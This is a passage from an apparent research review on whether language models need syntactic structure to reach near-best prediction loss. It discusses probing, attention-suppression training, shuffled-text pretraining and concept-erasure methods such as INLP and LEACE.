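Ordinary training on more complex grammars usually produces both low loss and structure that probes can find. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) derived a grammar of 2.5 million rules from English books. The lowest possible perplexity for masked prediction was 63.9, and their best masked model reached 71.1, an excess loss of 0.11 nats. A part-of-speech probe on that model scored about 90% on words that were not in the probe's training set. The probe did worse where the model's predictions were further from the true probabilities, with a rank correlation of −0.51. They conclude that a competent model has to represent parts of speech, but difficult contexts could also explain the correlation by making both the predictions and the probe worse.

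The models in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) came much closer to the best possible loss. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models on seven grammars, with sentences of up to 729 tokens and so much local ambiguity that parsing requires comparing many possible trees. The KL divergence from the true distribution was below 0.005 for every grammar, and linear probes recovered the non-terminals almost perfectly. Their BERT-like encoders did not encode the non-terminals in this way, but they also learned deeply nested grammars less well, so they are not clear evidence that a model can reach near-best loss without this structure.

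*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) showed that the inside–outside algorithm, which computes the probability of every possible constituent, is optimal for masked prediction on text from a PCFG. This is one theoretical reason to expect structure in masked models. The paper's probes recovered approximate parse trees and the algorithm's probabilities for individual spans. But a model could reach the optimal predictions another way, as the look-up table illustrates.

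Training order can affect representations more than performance. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained models on one part of a grammar, then on the whole grammar. This improved final performance only in models that were tiny relative to the grammar, but consistently produced representations that better reflected the grammar's parts. Like Liu's results, this suggests that equally good predictors can differ in how clearly they represent structure.

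*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) gives the clearest case of lower loss depending on deeper structure. The grammar has three levels of rules, with eight symbols at each level, and the model predicts only the last token of a sentence. Its loss falls in steps, and the plateaus match values calculated from the grammar. At the first plateau, about 1.21 nats, the model uses only the two preceding tokens and can't distinguish whether the last group in the sentence has two members or three. Loss falls to about 0.69 nats once the model can make this distinction, and further drops require information about symbols higher in the tree.

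Parley found that at each stage, linear probes became able to identify the hidden symbol needed to reach the lower loss. The highest symbol tested became readable last, from about the middle layer onwards, when the model approached the best possible loss. In this language, a model that ignores the upper levels has a higher loss. In Liu's masked task, the words on both sides may be enough for most predictions without the top of the tree, which could be why adversarial training lowered the probe scores while raising the loss so little.

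## Changing how models are trained on real text

Adversarial training on Liu's artificial grammar lowered the probing scores and barely raised the loss. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tried a related intervention on English, and the loss rose far more. They trained BERT with a penalty on attention between words that are neighbours in the parse tree, and compared it with the same model trained without the penalty.

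### A penalty on syntactic attention

αᵢⱼ is the weight that an attention head gives to word j when it updates the vector of word i. In ordinary training, some heads come to specialise in a grammatical relation. For example, one head may link nouns to their adjectives, and another may link verbs to their objects.

Chen and colleagues measure this specialisation with an attention-based parse score. For each head, they take a word's predicted parent in the dependency tree to be the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. They then keep the most accurate head for each relation. The score is the share of words for which the chosen head gives the correct parent. The researchers choose among BERT-base's 144 heads and must know a word's relation to use the right one. A high score therefore means that the dependency links are visible in the attention weights, not that the model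 could output a parse.

Training minimised

L = L_masked + λ Σ γ(i, j)

γ(i, j) = max αᵢⱼ + max αⱼᵢ

where L_masked is the usual loss on hidden words, the sum covers every pair of linked words, and each maximum runs over all heads in all layers. An automatic parser supplied the links. In "The old dog chased a cat", suppose the strongest weight from "dog" to "old" is 0.7 and the strongest from "old" to "dog" is 0.6. The pair then adds 1.3λ. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it.

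The researchers ran each setting with three random seeds. The losses below leave out the penalty. Random guessing would give a BLiMP accuracy of 0.50.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
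| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Lasting suppression raised the loss by 0.25 nats at 100,000 steps, a 28% increase in perplexity. The ordinary model's loss fell by less than that, 0.22 nats, over its next 200,000 steps of training. By that standard the suppressed model is not near-best, so this result can't refute the rediscovery hypothesis.

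The 0.25-nat increase in loss also shouldn't be attributed entirely to missing grammar. Promoting syntactic attention raised the loss by 0.62 nats, and BLiMP accuracy didn't fall. Any term that moves attention away from where prediction alone would put it is likely to raise the loss, whether it favours or opposes syntax. A penalty on unrelated word pairs the same distance apart would have helped to separate this effect from the effect of missing grammar.

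### Equal loss, different grammar

The table also lets us compare the models at equal loss, which Chen and colleagues don't do. After 300,000 steps the suppressed model had a loss of 1.76, almost the same as the ordinary model's 1.77 after 100,000. On GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks for which researchers train each model further, the suppressed model scored 0.73 and the ordinary model 0.74. But the suppressed model had a much weaker preference for grammatical sentences, with a BLiMP accuracy of 0.62 against the ordinary model's 0.74.

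The standard errors on those two BLiMP figures are 0.05 and 0.02, so the gap is a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The promoted model's results are further evidence of the same pattern. At 300,000 steps, its loss was 0.41 nats worse than the suppressed model's, but its BLiMP accuracy was 15 points higher. When training interferes with attention, one model can evidently have worse average loss than another but better grammatical accuracy. This is plausible because BLiMP tests contrasts that decide few of the words in ordinary text.

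### What the suppressed model learned instead

In ordinary training, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The parse score jumped at the start of that fall, and BLiMP accuracy began its sharpest rise soon after. Under suppression, neither rise was clear, but the loss curve bent earlier, at about 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had found another way to predict words.

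To find out what it was, they hid one token in text segments of different lengths and recorded the probability the model gave to that token. Around the early bend, the suppressed model began to improve on long segments first and on shorter ones later. Its attention also depended less on distance, and the nearest words no longer received most of the weight. The researchers infer that the model relied on related words anywhere in the passage instead of on local syntax. For example, it might guess "dog" because "leash" occurred thirty words earlier.

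The two strategies seem to compete. Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps made the model slightly better at 100,000 steps, but this advantage disappeared by 300,000. Lifting the penalty during the bend at 6,000 steps produced the worst models on every measure. When suppression lasted longer, the parse score never jumped, even after the penalty was lifted. So a training run can settle into a less syntactic way of predicting and stay there, but in these experiments this led to higher loss.

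Chen and colleagues also tested 25 ordinary BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, and found no significant correlation between the parse score and either the loss or BLiMP. But they report R² values of −2,821 and −317, and a line fitted with an intercept cannot have a negative R² on its own data. These values may come from treating the parse score itself as a prediction of the loss, in which case they would not measure correlation. The scatter plots are better evidence, but these models, like CoVe's best pruned ones, differ too little in quality for a real relation to be easy to see.

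### From attention weights to vectors

Chen and colleagues did not probe the models' vectors, and attention weights are an uncertain substitute for probing. The penalty counts only the strongest attention weight between two words. If 20 heads each gave a word's parent a weight of 0.05, the penalty would be small, yet together the heads could pass on much information about the parent. Information can also travel in two steps. Attention can copy information about the subject into a comma's vector in one layer, then from the comma's vector into the verb's in the next, and neither step has to follow a syntactic link.

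The opposite error is also possible, because a head may attend strongly to a word's parent while the rest of the network makes little use of the information it collects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the long dispute over whether attention explains a model's behaviour, and allow that their penalty may have affected something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than that attention itself. Wen and colleagues' proof about bracket languages shows how attention can differ from what the vectors hold, since a layer could spread its attention evenly while the vectors held each bracket's depth.

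The fall in BLiMP accuracy shows that suppression changed more than the attention maps. It doesn't show how much grammar the vectors kept under suppression, because a model can hold information that its output doesn't reflect, as the early Pythia checkpoints did for subject–verb agreement. Edge probes and a structural probe on the saved checkpoints, starting with the matched pair at a loss of about 1.76, would show this.

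### Training tasks with little to do with language

Another way to separate loss from linguistic structure is to look for good probing scores in models that never learned to predict words. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras trained BERT on five tasks. The first was the usual one, predicting hidden words. The second was detecting tokens that they had replaced with others from the same sentence or from the vocabulary.

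In one of the three tasks without linguistic motivation, the model predicted only the first character of a hidden token. In another, it predicted the sum of the token's character codes, modulo 5. For "cat", the codes 99, 97 and 116 add up to 312, so the answer is 2. In the third, it predicted which of five labels had been randomly assigned to the hidden token.

The probes were small neural networks trained on 100,000 labelled sentences. Their input was the vector for a marker at the start of each sentence, taken from whichever layer worked best. The figures are percentages, and those for the untrained network come from earlier work by Jawahar and colleagues.

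| Training task | Depth of parse tree | Top constituents | Swapped neighbouring words | Number of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 41.5 | 76.9 | 86.5 | 87.4 |
| Altered words | 45.2 | 83.6 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| First character | 43.4 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
| Character codes | 43.3 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 89.1 |
| Random labels | 39.6 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 74.3 |
| None | 29.8 | 55.2 | 50.1 | 67.4 |

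The model trained on character codes beat the ordinary masked model on three of these four tests. (The paper's text gives 83.6% as the masked model's score on top constituents, but its table lists that score for the model that detects altered words.) A model can thus score well on syntactic probes without being trained to predict whole words, perhaps because the easiest way to predict a hidden word's character codes is to work out the word first.

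That explanation doesn't work for random labels. If nothing in the text predicts a label, the best possible loss is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and knowing English can't lower it. Yet the model scored 16 points above the untrained network on top constituents. In a smaller version with four layers, the random-label model scored higher than the masked one on that test, 75.8% to 73.1%. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the models mainly learn which words occur together, but learning this wouldn't help a model predict random labels either. The model more likely scored well because a non-linear probe with 100,000 examples can extract a lot from vectors that merely preserve the words of the sentence.

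The models differ more on the test with swapped words, where the random-label model scored almost 18 points below the masked one. This suggests that the differences on other tests are small partly because those tests are easy. An experimenter could get comparable losses for the five models by freezing each network and training a new output head to predict hidden words.

### Shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on the usual task, but with text from books and Wikipedia in which the words of each sentence were in random order. "The old dog chased a cat" might become "dog a The cat old chased". No word could stay in its original place. In milder versions, they shuffled runs of two, three or four words and kept the order within each run. As a baseline, they trained on words drawn at random from the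 whole corpus in proportion to their frequency, which removed almost all information about which words occur together.

After fine-tuning on normally ordered examples, the model pretrained on fully shuffled text averaged within 3.3 points of the ordinary model on GLUE and a paraphrase test. The model pretrained on randomly drawn words was 18 points behind the ordinary model. Sinha and colleagues conclude that word co-occurrence, not grammar, explains most of masked training's success.

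They then trained probes to find each word's parent in the Penn Treebank. They also tested subject–verb agreement by checking whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Training text | Non-linear probe (% of parents found) | Linear probe (% of parents found) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 87.0 | 66.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled runs of four words | 85.6 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
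| Shuffled runs of two words | 84.7 | 64.7 | 61.3 |
| Shuffled single words | 79.4 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn from the whole corpus | 80.1 | 57.3 | 65.4 |

The model in the bottom row never saw a real sentence, yet it did just as well on this probe as the model trained on fully shuffled text, which scored 79.4%. The floor for this probe is therefore about 80%, and natural order adds only seven points. By this measure, full shuffling removed everything that training on real sentences contributes. Agreement scores differ far more between models. The model trained on shuffled runs of four words almost matched the ordinary one on both probes but trailed it by 24 points on agreement, where guessing gives 50%.

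These models don't predict English well either. Sinha and colleagues found that perplexity on Wikipedia text rose steadily as the training text went from natural order, through finer and finer shuffling, to randomly drawn words. Models trained on shuffled sentences had lower perplexity than those trained on randomly drawn words, but they scored no better on parsing. Learning which words occur together therefore improves prediction without adding any syntax that these probes can detect.

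A model trained on shuffled text may still be close to the best possible loss on shuffled text, where grammar helps much less. To reach near-best loss, a model has to learn the regularities of its training data, whatever they are. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extends this idea to rules that no human language has. The study trained GPT-2 on several languages and on altered versions of them, such as Italian with each sentence reversed from the fourth token onwards, and concluded that such models fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

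### Word order that survived the shuffling

The shuffled text kept some of its original word order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) points out that Sinha's team shuffled whole words before splitting them into subword tokens. The pieces of a word such as "un-happi-ness" stayed together in order, so the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions matter. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Even when Ravishankar's team shuffled after splitting, small models picked up some information about position, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

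They tested the released models with a linear classifier trained to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence. Trained on 10,000 examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the ordinary model, 71.8% for the fully shuffled one and 50.2% for a model without any position information. On another probe, for dependency links, the shuffled model came closest to the ordinary one on links between adjacent words.

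The shuffled model also fell further behind on tests that depend more on who did what to whom. It scored 61.1 on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, against 73.5 for the unshuffled model. On WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference where guessing would score 50%, it scored 55.7% against 62.9%. These results weaken the claim that word order hardly matters in pretraining. They also mean that we can't use the shuffled models' probing scores to determine what a model learns from text with no word order.

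Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) report a result that appears to go much further. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, they trained the structural probe on the fully shuffled RoBERTa and got a best UUAS of 9.3, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base. They conclude that the shuffled model does not recover dependency trees at any depth.

That number is suspiciously low. A true tree over n words has n − 1 edges among n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a random tree gets 2/n of the edges right on average. For a sentence of 22 words, about the length of a newspaper sentence, this is 9.1%. The probe did no better than chance, although static vectors from ELMo reach 26.8 and linear probes have found both word order and many words' syntactic parents in the same shuffled model. A technical fault or a failure to fit the probe would explain this at least as well as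 a total absence of syntax. Until someone repeats the measurement with an untrained RoBERTa for comparison, it is poor evidence that training on shuffled text leaves no syntax in the vectors.

### Adding structure before or during pretraining

More recent studies have mostly tried to add structure. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-2-style models that learn to produce sentences together with the brackets of their parse trees. It replaced the real trees with trivial ones, in which every bracket opens at the left edge or every bracket closes at the right edge. This kept the longer sequences and extra computation but removed the syntax. Perplexity got worse and scores on tests of syntactic generalisation got much worse, so real trees help prediction when a model has to use brackets.

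Training on artificial structure before real text gives a less clear result. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models for 500 steps on a language of matching brackets, such as "( [ ( ] ) )", and then on 21 billion tokens of ordinary data. Earlier work had attributed the benefits of this first stage to a head start in grammar.

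Across three model sizes and four mixtures of training data, the warm-up usually improved scores on ten language benchmarks. The average gain exceeded the variation between checkpoints in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the gain on BLiMP did so in only one. In all 12, the models got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. A warm-up on cellular automata, which have no nested structure, worked about as well as one on brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to retrieve items from far back in the text, not grammar.

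Their longest runs also show that BLiMP scores can be unstable. With 3 billion weights and web text, the warmed-up model scored 3.1 points higher than an otherwise identical model without the warm-up after 42 billion tokens, and 15.5 points lower after 100 billion, although its benchmark average was higher both times. Those are single runs of a different kind of model, but a swing that large is a reason for caution about the 12-point gap between Chen's suppressed and ordinary BERTs.

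## Removing linguistic information from trained models

Researchers can also remove linguistic information from a trained model, which is called erasure. They change the model's vectors until a probe can no longer recover an annotation such as part of speech, then measure how much worse the model predicts words. Nikoulina and colleagues used erasure to test the rediscovery hypothesis. If a model needs linguistic knowledge to perform at its best, its loss should rise when that knowledge is removed.

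Removing linguistic information from a trained model raises its loss, often steeply. How much this proves depends on what else the procedure removes and whether the rest of the network can adjust.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier U to predict the annotation from the vectors.
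2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of U, the set of vectors x for which Ux = 0. This deletes exactly the components that the classifier used.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again. Stop when no linear classifier beats always choosing the most common label.

A four-vector example from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows how removal works and what can go wrong. Suppose each word has a vector of two numbers. The first, x₁, is 1 or −1 and records something unrelated to word class, such as whether the word is formal. The second is x₂ = x₁ + z, where z is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs.

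| Word | Original vector | After one INLP round | After two INLP rounds | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal noun | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Informal noun | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Formal verb | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Informal verb | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The difference x₂ − x₁ separates nouns from verbs perfectly, so the first classifier uses it. The classifier's nullspace is the diagonal line x₂ = x₁, and after the words are projected onto that line, the classifier can no longer tell nouns from verbs. But nouns now lie further up the diagonal on average, and a new classifier with its boundary at (1, 1) gets three out of four words right. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes the only remaining direction and moves every word to (0, 0). This erases word class, but it also erases formality,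 which is unrelated to word class.

### Closed-form erasure

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids this damage by calculating the smallest sufficient change directly. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy, exactly when every class has the same mean vector. A linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if each vector were replaced by its class mean. If all the means are equal, the classifier would then receive the same input every time and could only make a constant guess.

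LEACE first subtracts the overall mean and rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. It then finds the part of each rescaled vector that lies in the directions correlated with the labels, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from the original vector:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean vector, W does the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the directions correlated with the labels.

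In the example, the nouns have a mean of (0, 1) and the verbs a mean of (0, −1). LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, the best estimate of x₂ that doesn't depend on word class. This makes nouns and verbs coincide but preserves formality. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting x₂ to zero and 3 for the two rounds of INLP.

INLP also removes far more dimensions than LEACE in real models. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT-base's 768-dimensional vectors. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly readable.

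### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky proposed in 2015, changes the network's weights instead of editing its vectors afterwards. The experimenter adds a classifier that predicts tags from the vectors and trains it alongside the word predictor. A layer between the network and the classifier multiplies the classifier's gradient by −λ before it reaches the network, so each update makes the tags harder for the current classifier to predict, whereas the ordinary gradient would make them easier. The word-prediction loss still trains the network to predict words well.

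Nikoulina and colleagues applied this to a RoBERTa that they had already trained, with OntoNotes part-of-speech tags as the target:

| λ | Pretraining loss | Tag accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.062 | .942 |
| 0.1 | 2.070 | .920 |
| 1 | 2.647 | .917 |
| 10 | 5.808 | .880 |
| 100 | 6.473 | .828 |

At λ = 100, the loss has risen by 4.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 80 if the losses are in nats. A linear probe still labels 83% of words correctly, compared with 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag, so missing tag information can't explain such poor predictions. This is the opposite of the adversarial translation result, in which probe accuracy fell sharply for a moderate rise in loss.

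A likely reason is that the reversed term has no lower limit. The network can keep lowering its total loss by making the tag classifier confidently wrong, and at high λ this outweighs word prediction. A newly trained classifier can still recover the tags. At the smallest λ, by contrast, accuracy fell by 2.2 points while loss rose by only 0.008. Some of the tag information therefore seems removable with little increase in loss, though the method never came close to removing the rest.

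When Nikoulina and colleagues pretrained models from scratch with gradient reversal, they did reduce the probe to guessing the most common label. The loss rose by 6.16 for coarse part-of-speech tags and by exactly as much for named entities, though two such different annotations are unlikely to matter equally for prediction. The team attributes the large increases to training getting stuck in a bad local minimum, so the increases reflect failed training more than how much the annotations help prediction.

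### The cost of projecting out tags

INLP gave more plausible figures. Nikoulina and colleagues applied it to the last layer of a pretrained BERT-base, then refitted only the output layer to the changed vectors.

| Erased annotation | Increase in BERT's loss | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 0.70 | 2.0 |
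| OntoNotes part-of-speech tags | 0.87 | 2.4 |

(The multipliers again hold only if the unit is nats.) SGNS, the word2vec model, produced the same ranking. Nikoulina and colleagues use these increases to test ρ, a coefficient that predicts them from the text and its annotation alone.

Even the smallest increase is more than ten times the excess loss of Liu's adversarially trained Transformer, so by that standard none of these edited models is near-best. But the ranking partly reflects how INLP decides when to stop. Most words are not part of a name, so an entity probe's accuracy falls to that of always guessing the most common label after relatively few rounds. Fine-grained tags have no such dominant label, so they need many more rounds. Nikoulina's team noticed this effect when they merged tags artificially. When the most common label covered fewer words, INLP ran for more rounds, deleted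 more information and left a higher loss. They don't compare their increases with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions, which would show how much of the damage comes from deleting directions of any kind.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did include that control in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to erase information about six annotations from BERT-base's last layer, then counted how often the model still predicted the right word. The table gives results for words hidden from the model, as in pretraining. The intact model predicted about 57% of them correctly.

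| Erased annotation | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions deleted | Words right after INLP (%) | Words right after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
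| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Erasing part-of-speech tags or entities with INLP did clearly more damage than random deletion. Erasing phrase boundaries did hardly any damage, although a probe could find them quite well, and it slightly improved word prediction when the words were visible in the input. The dependency result is uninformative because INLP removed 820 directions, more than BERT-base has dimensions, so nothing was left of the representation.

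Part-of-speech information mattered most for function words. Erasing the coarse tags cut the model's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence the model replaced "and" with "rotate". Knowing the next word's part of speech leaves only a few candidates if it is a determiner, but thousands if it is a noun.

Using visible words, Elazar and colleagues also compared the probe accuracy for each annotation with how much removing that information affected word prediction. The rank correlation was only 0.085, and they concluded that a high probing score doesn't show that a model uses the information. But raw accuracy is a poor measure here, because always choosing the most common entity label already gives 86%. Subtracting the most common label's share from each score raises the rank correlation with the drop in word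 accuracy to 0.77. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.89 with only six annotations.

A model may also use linguistic information in earlier layers even if erasing it from the last layer has little effect. When Elazar's team erased phrase boundaries from one earlier layer at a time, the largest effects on BERT's predictions of hidden words came from layers 5 to 7, though the effect for phrase starts was still small. This fits with BERT using phrase structure in its middle layers to work out a word and no longer needing it at the top.

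### Repeating the tests with LEACE

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the tests for dependency labels and both sets of part-of-speech tags. With INLP, the results for dependency labels and fine tags failed the control because deleting random directions hurt word prediction more than deleting the chosen ones.

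LEACE gave smaller but much clearer effects. Accuracy on hidden words fell from 57.0% to 48.2% when dependency labels were removed, to 37.6% for fine tags and to 50.4% for coarse tags. Deleting the same number of random directions never lowered accuracy by more than half a point. Mean projection, a simpler method that deletes the differences between class means, gave similar results. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already found that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining information less.

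For coarse tags, then, INLP made the effect look more than three times as large as LEACE did. Nikoulina also used INLP, so the loss increases reported there are probably too high, although refitting the output layer would have offset some of the damage. The choice of method also changes where in the network a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

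### Erasure in larger models

Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from every layer of larger next-token models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the input of the first layer, erased the part-of-speech information there, and passed the changed vectors on. They then fit LEACE again at each later layer, instead of fitting every layer to the intact model, because each erasure changes the vectors that later layers receive. The losses below are in bits per byte of text.

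| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Guessing by token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing linearly encoded part-of-speech information multiplied the loss by 2.5 to 5.6, while random erasure did little harm. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on that information, which seems right for these trained models.

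The figures for Pythia also show why such increases overstate the value of the tags. Predicting from token frequency alone, without any context, would give a loss of 2.66, so removing part-of-speech information can't raise the loss of the best available prediction above that. At least 0.9 bits of the 6.9B model's increase must therefore come from frozen layers processing vectors unlike any they received in training.

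Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, worked with a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. They grouped sentences with the same sequence of part-of-speech tags, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Averaging the vectors of such sentences gives a "syntactic centroid", in which differences of meaning should largely cancel out. To erase the syntax from another sentence x with the same tag sequence, they subtracted its component along that centroid S:

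x − (x·S / |S|²) S

They then measured how similar the model's vectors were for sentences with matching syntax, on a scale where unrelated sentences score 0. When they concatenated the vectors of the last six tokens, similarity was above 0.7 in every layer, and subtracting the centroid for the sentences' shared tag sequence removed a significant part of it. Subtracting the centroid for a different tag sequence generally removed less, but it also had a strong effect in the middle layers. Syntax is therefore at least partly linear in a very large model as well. The study measured similarity rather than prediction loss, so we can't tell how much the erased syntax helped the model predict text.

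### Damage beyond the target

Subtracting the syntactic centroids also affected Acevedo's measures of meaning, although removing meaning barely affected syntax. Such side effects are hard to avoid. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma found that the probe gave some weight to other features even under conditions that favoured learning only the target concept. In English, part of speech is correlated with a word's frequency, position and neighbours. LEACE makes the smallest edit that hides the tags, but that edit can also remove information about these other features, because it removes whatever is linearly correlated with the labels.

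Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving the model the true labels back and retraining the output layer. If the removal had erased only the labels, accuracy should recover. After INLP, it recovered for coarse tags but reached only 20% for dependency labels. In Dobrzeniecka's tests with LEACE, it rose to 64–67% for all three annotations, above the original 57%. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because knowing the true tag of a hidden word strongly helps prediction. The intact model never had that information, so it could make up for other losses.

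### Information that survives erasure

Linear erasure can also leave behind information that a non-linear classifier can recover. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to hide gender associations in GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%.

The LEACE results for BERT imply the same for grammar. After Dobrzeniecka's team erased the fine tags, a linear probe identified only about 16% of them, yet BERT still predicted 37.6% of hidden words correctly. A word usually determines most of its tag, so looking up the words BERT predicts would recover far more than 16% of the tags. The vectors must still have held that information in a form that a linear probe can't use. A theorem about models with zero information on an annotation therefore doesn't apply to these edited models.

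Linear erasure can be incomplete. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test that removed the directions encoding which of eleven languages a text is in. The original probe then fell close to chance in most models, but a retrained probe stayed close to perfect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the removal of information about whether a model's answer was correct. After 32 rounds of INLP on Mistral-7B, a classifier still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. Another linear method, RLACE, reduced this to chance.

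As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes for LEACE, erasing information over a whole dataset can also leave it within parts of the dataset. For example, nouns and verbs might have the same mean vector overall but different means among words that follow "to", and a later layer that can detect "to" could use the difference.

Non-linear erasers exist, but stronger erasure leaves less room for other information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept became steadily harder to recover as the eraser kept fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers guarantees under certain conditions and tests them on attributes such as gender. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every non-linear probe without damaging the other information in the vector, unless the process that produced the data is known in detail.

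### Reliance and necessity

Even if an eraser removed part of speech completely and changed nothing else, a rise in loss would only show that this particular trained model relied on the information. Its later layers learned to work with vectors that contained the tags, and they can't learn another method while they are frozen. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) states that such tests are meant to explain a model's predictions, not to find out whether training could restore what was removed. Nikoulina's refitted output layer allows some adjustment, but the layers that compute the vectors don't change.

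For part of speech, a simpler argument works without erasure. A model that gives the right probability to every possible next word also gives the right total probability to nouns, which is the sum over all of them. Its prediction therefore contains some information about the next word's part of speech. This argument doesn't extend to phrase boundaries or parse trees, which describe how the words of the context fit together. The adversarial translation result concerns those structures, and the evidence from erasure is weakest for them.

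Testing whether a model needs linguistic information to reach near-best loss would require keeping that information out during training. Belrose and colleagues suggest building concept scrubbing into pretraining, but leave open whether the model would learn to encode the tags non-linearly instead. If a model trained this way reached near-best loss, linearly readable tags would be unnecessary, and non-linear probes would then be needed to test whether the information was absent or encoded in another form.

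## Comparisons across released models

Researchers have also compared released models, without modifying them, to see whether the ones that handle language better also hold more structure that probes can find. These comparisons cover many designs and sizes, but few include the pretraining loss. Most relate a probing score to model size or to grammatical accuracy, or relate grammatical accuracy to perplexity.

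### Probing scores and BLiMP accuracy in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether syntactic probing scores predict how well a model tells grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They used 21 next-token models (including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma), seven encoders such as RoBERTa, and four sizes of T5. These 32 models had up to 8 billion weights.

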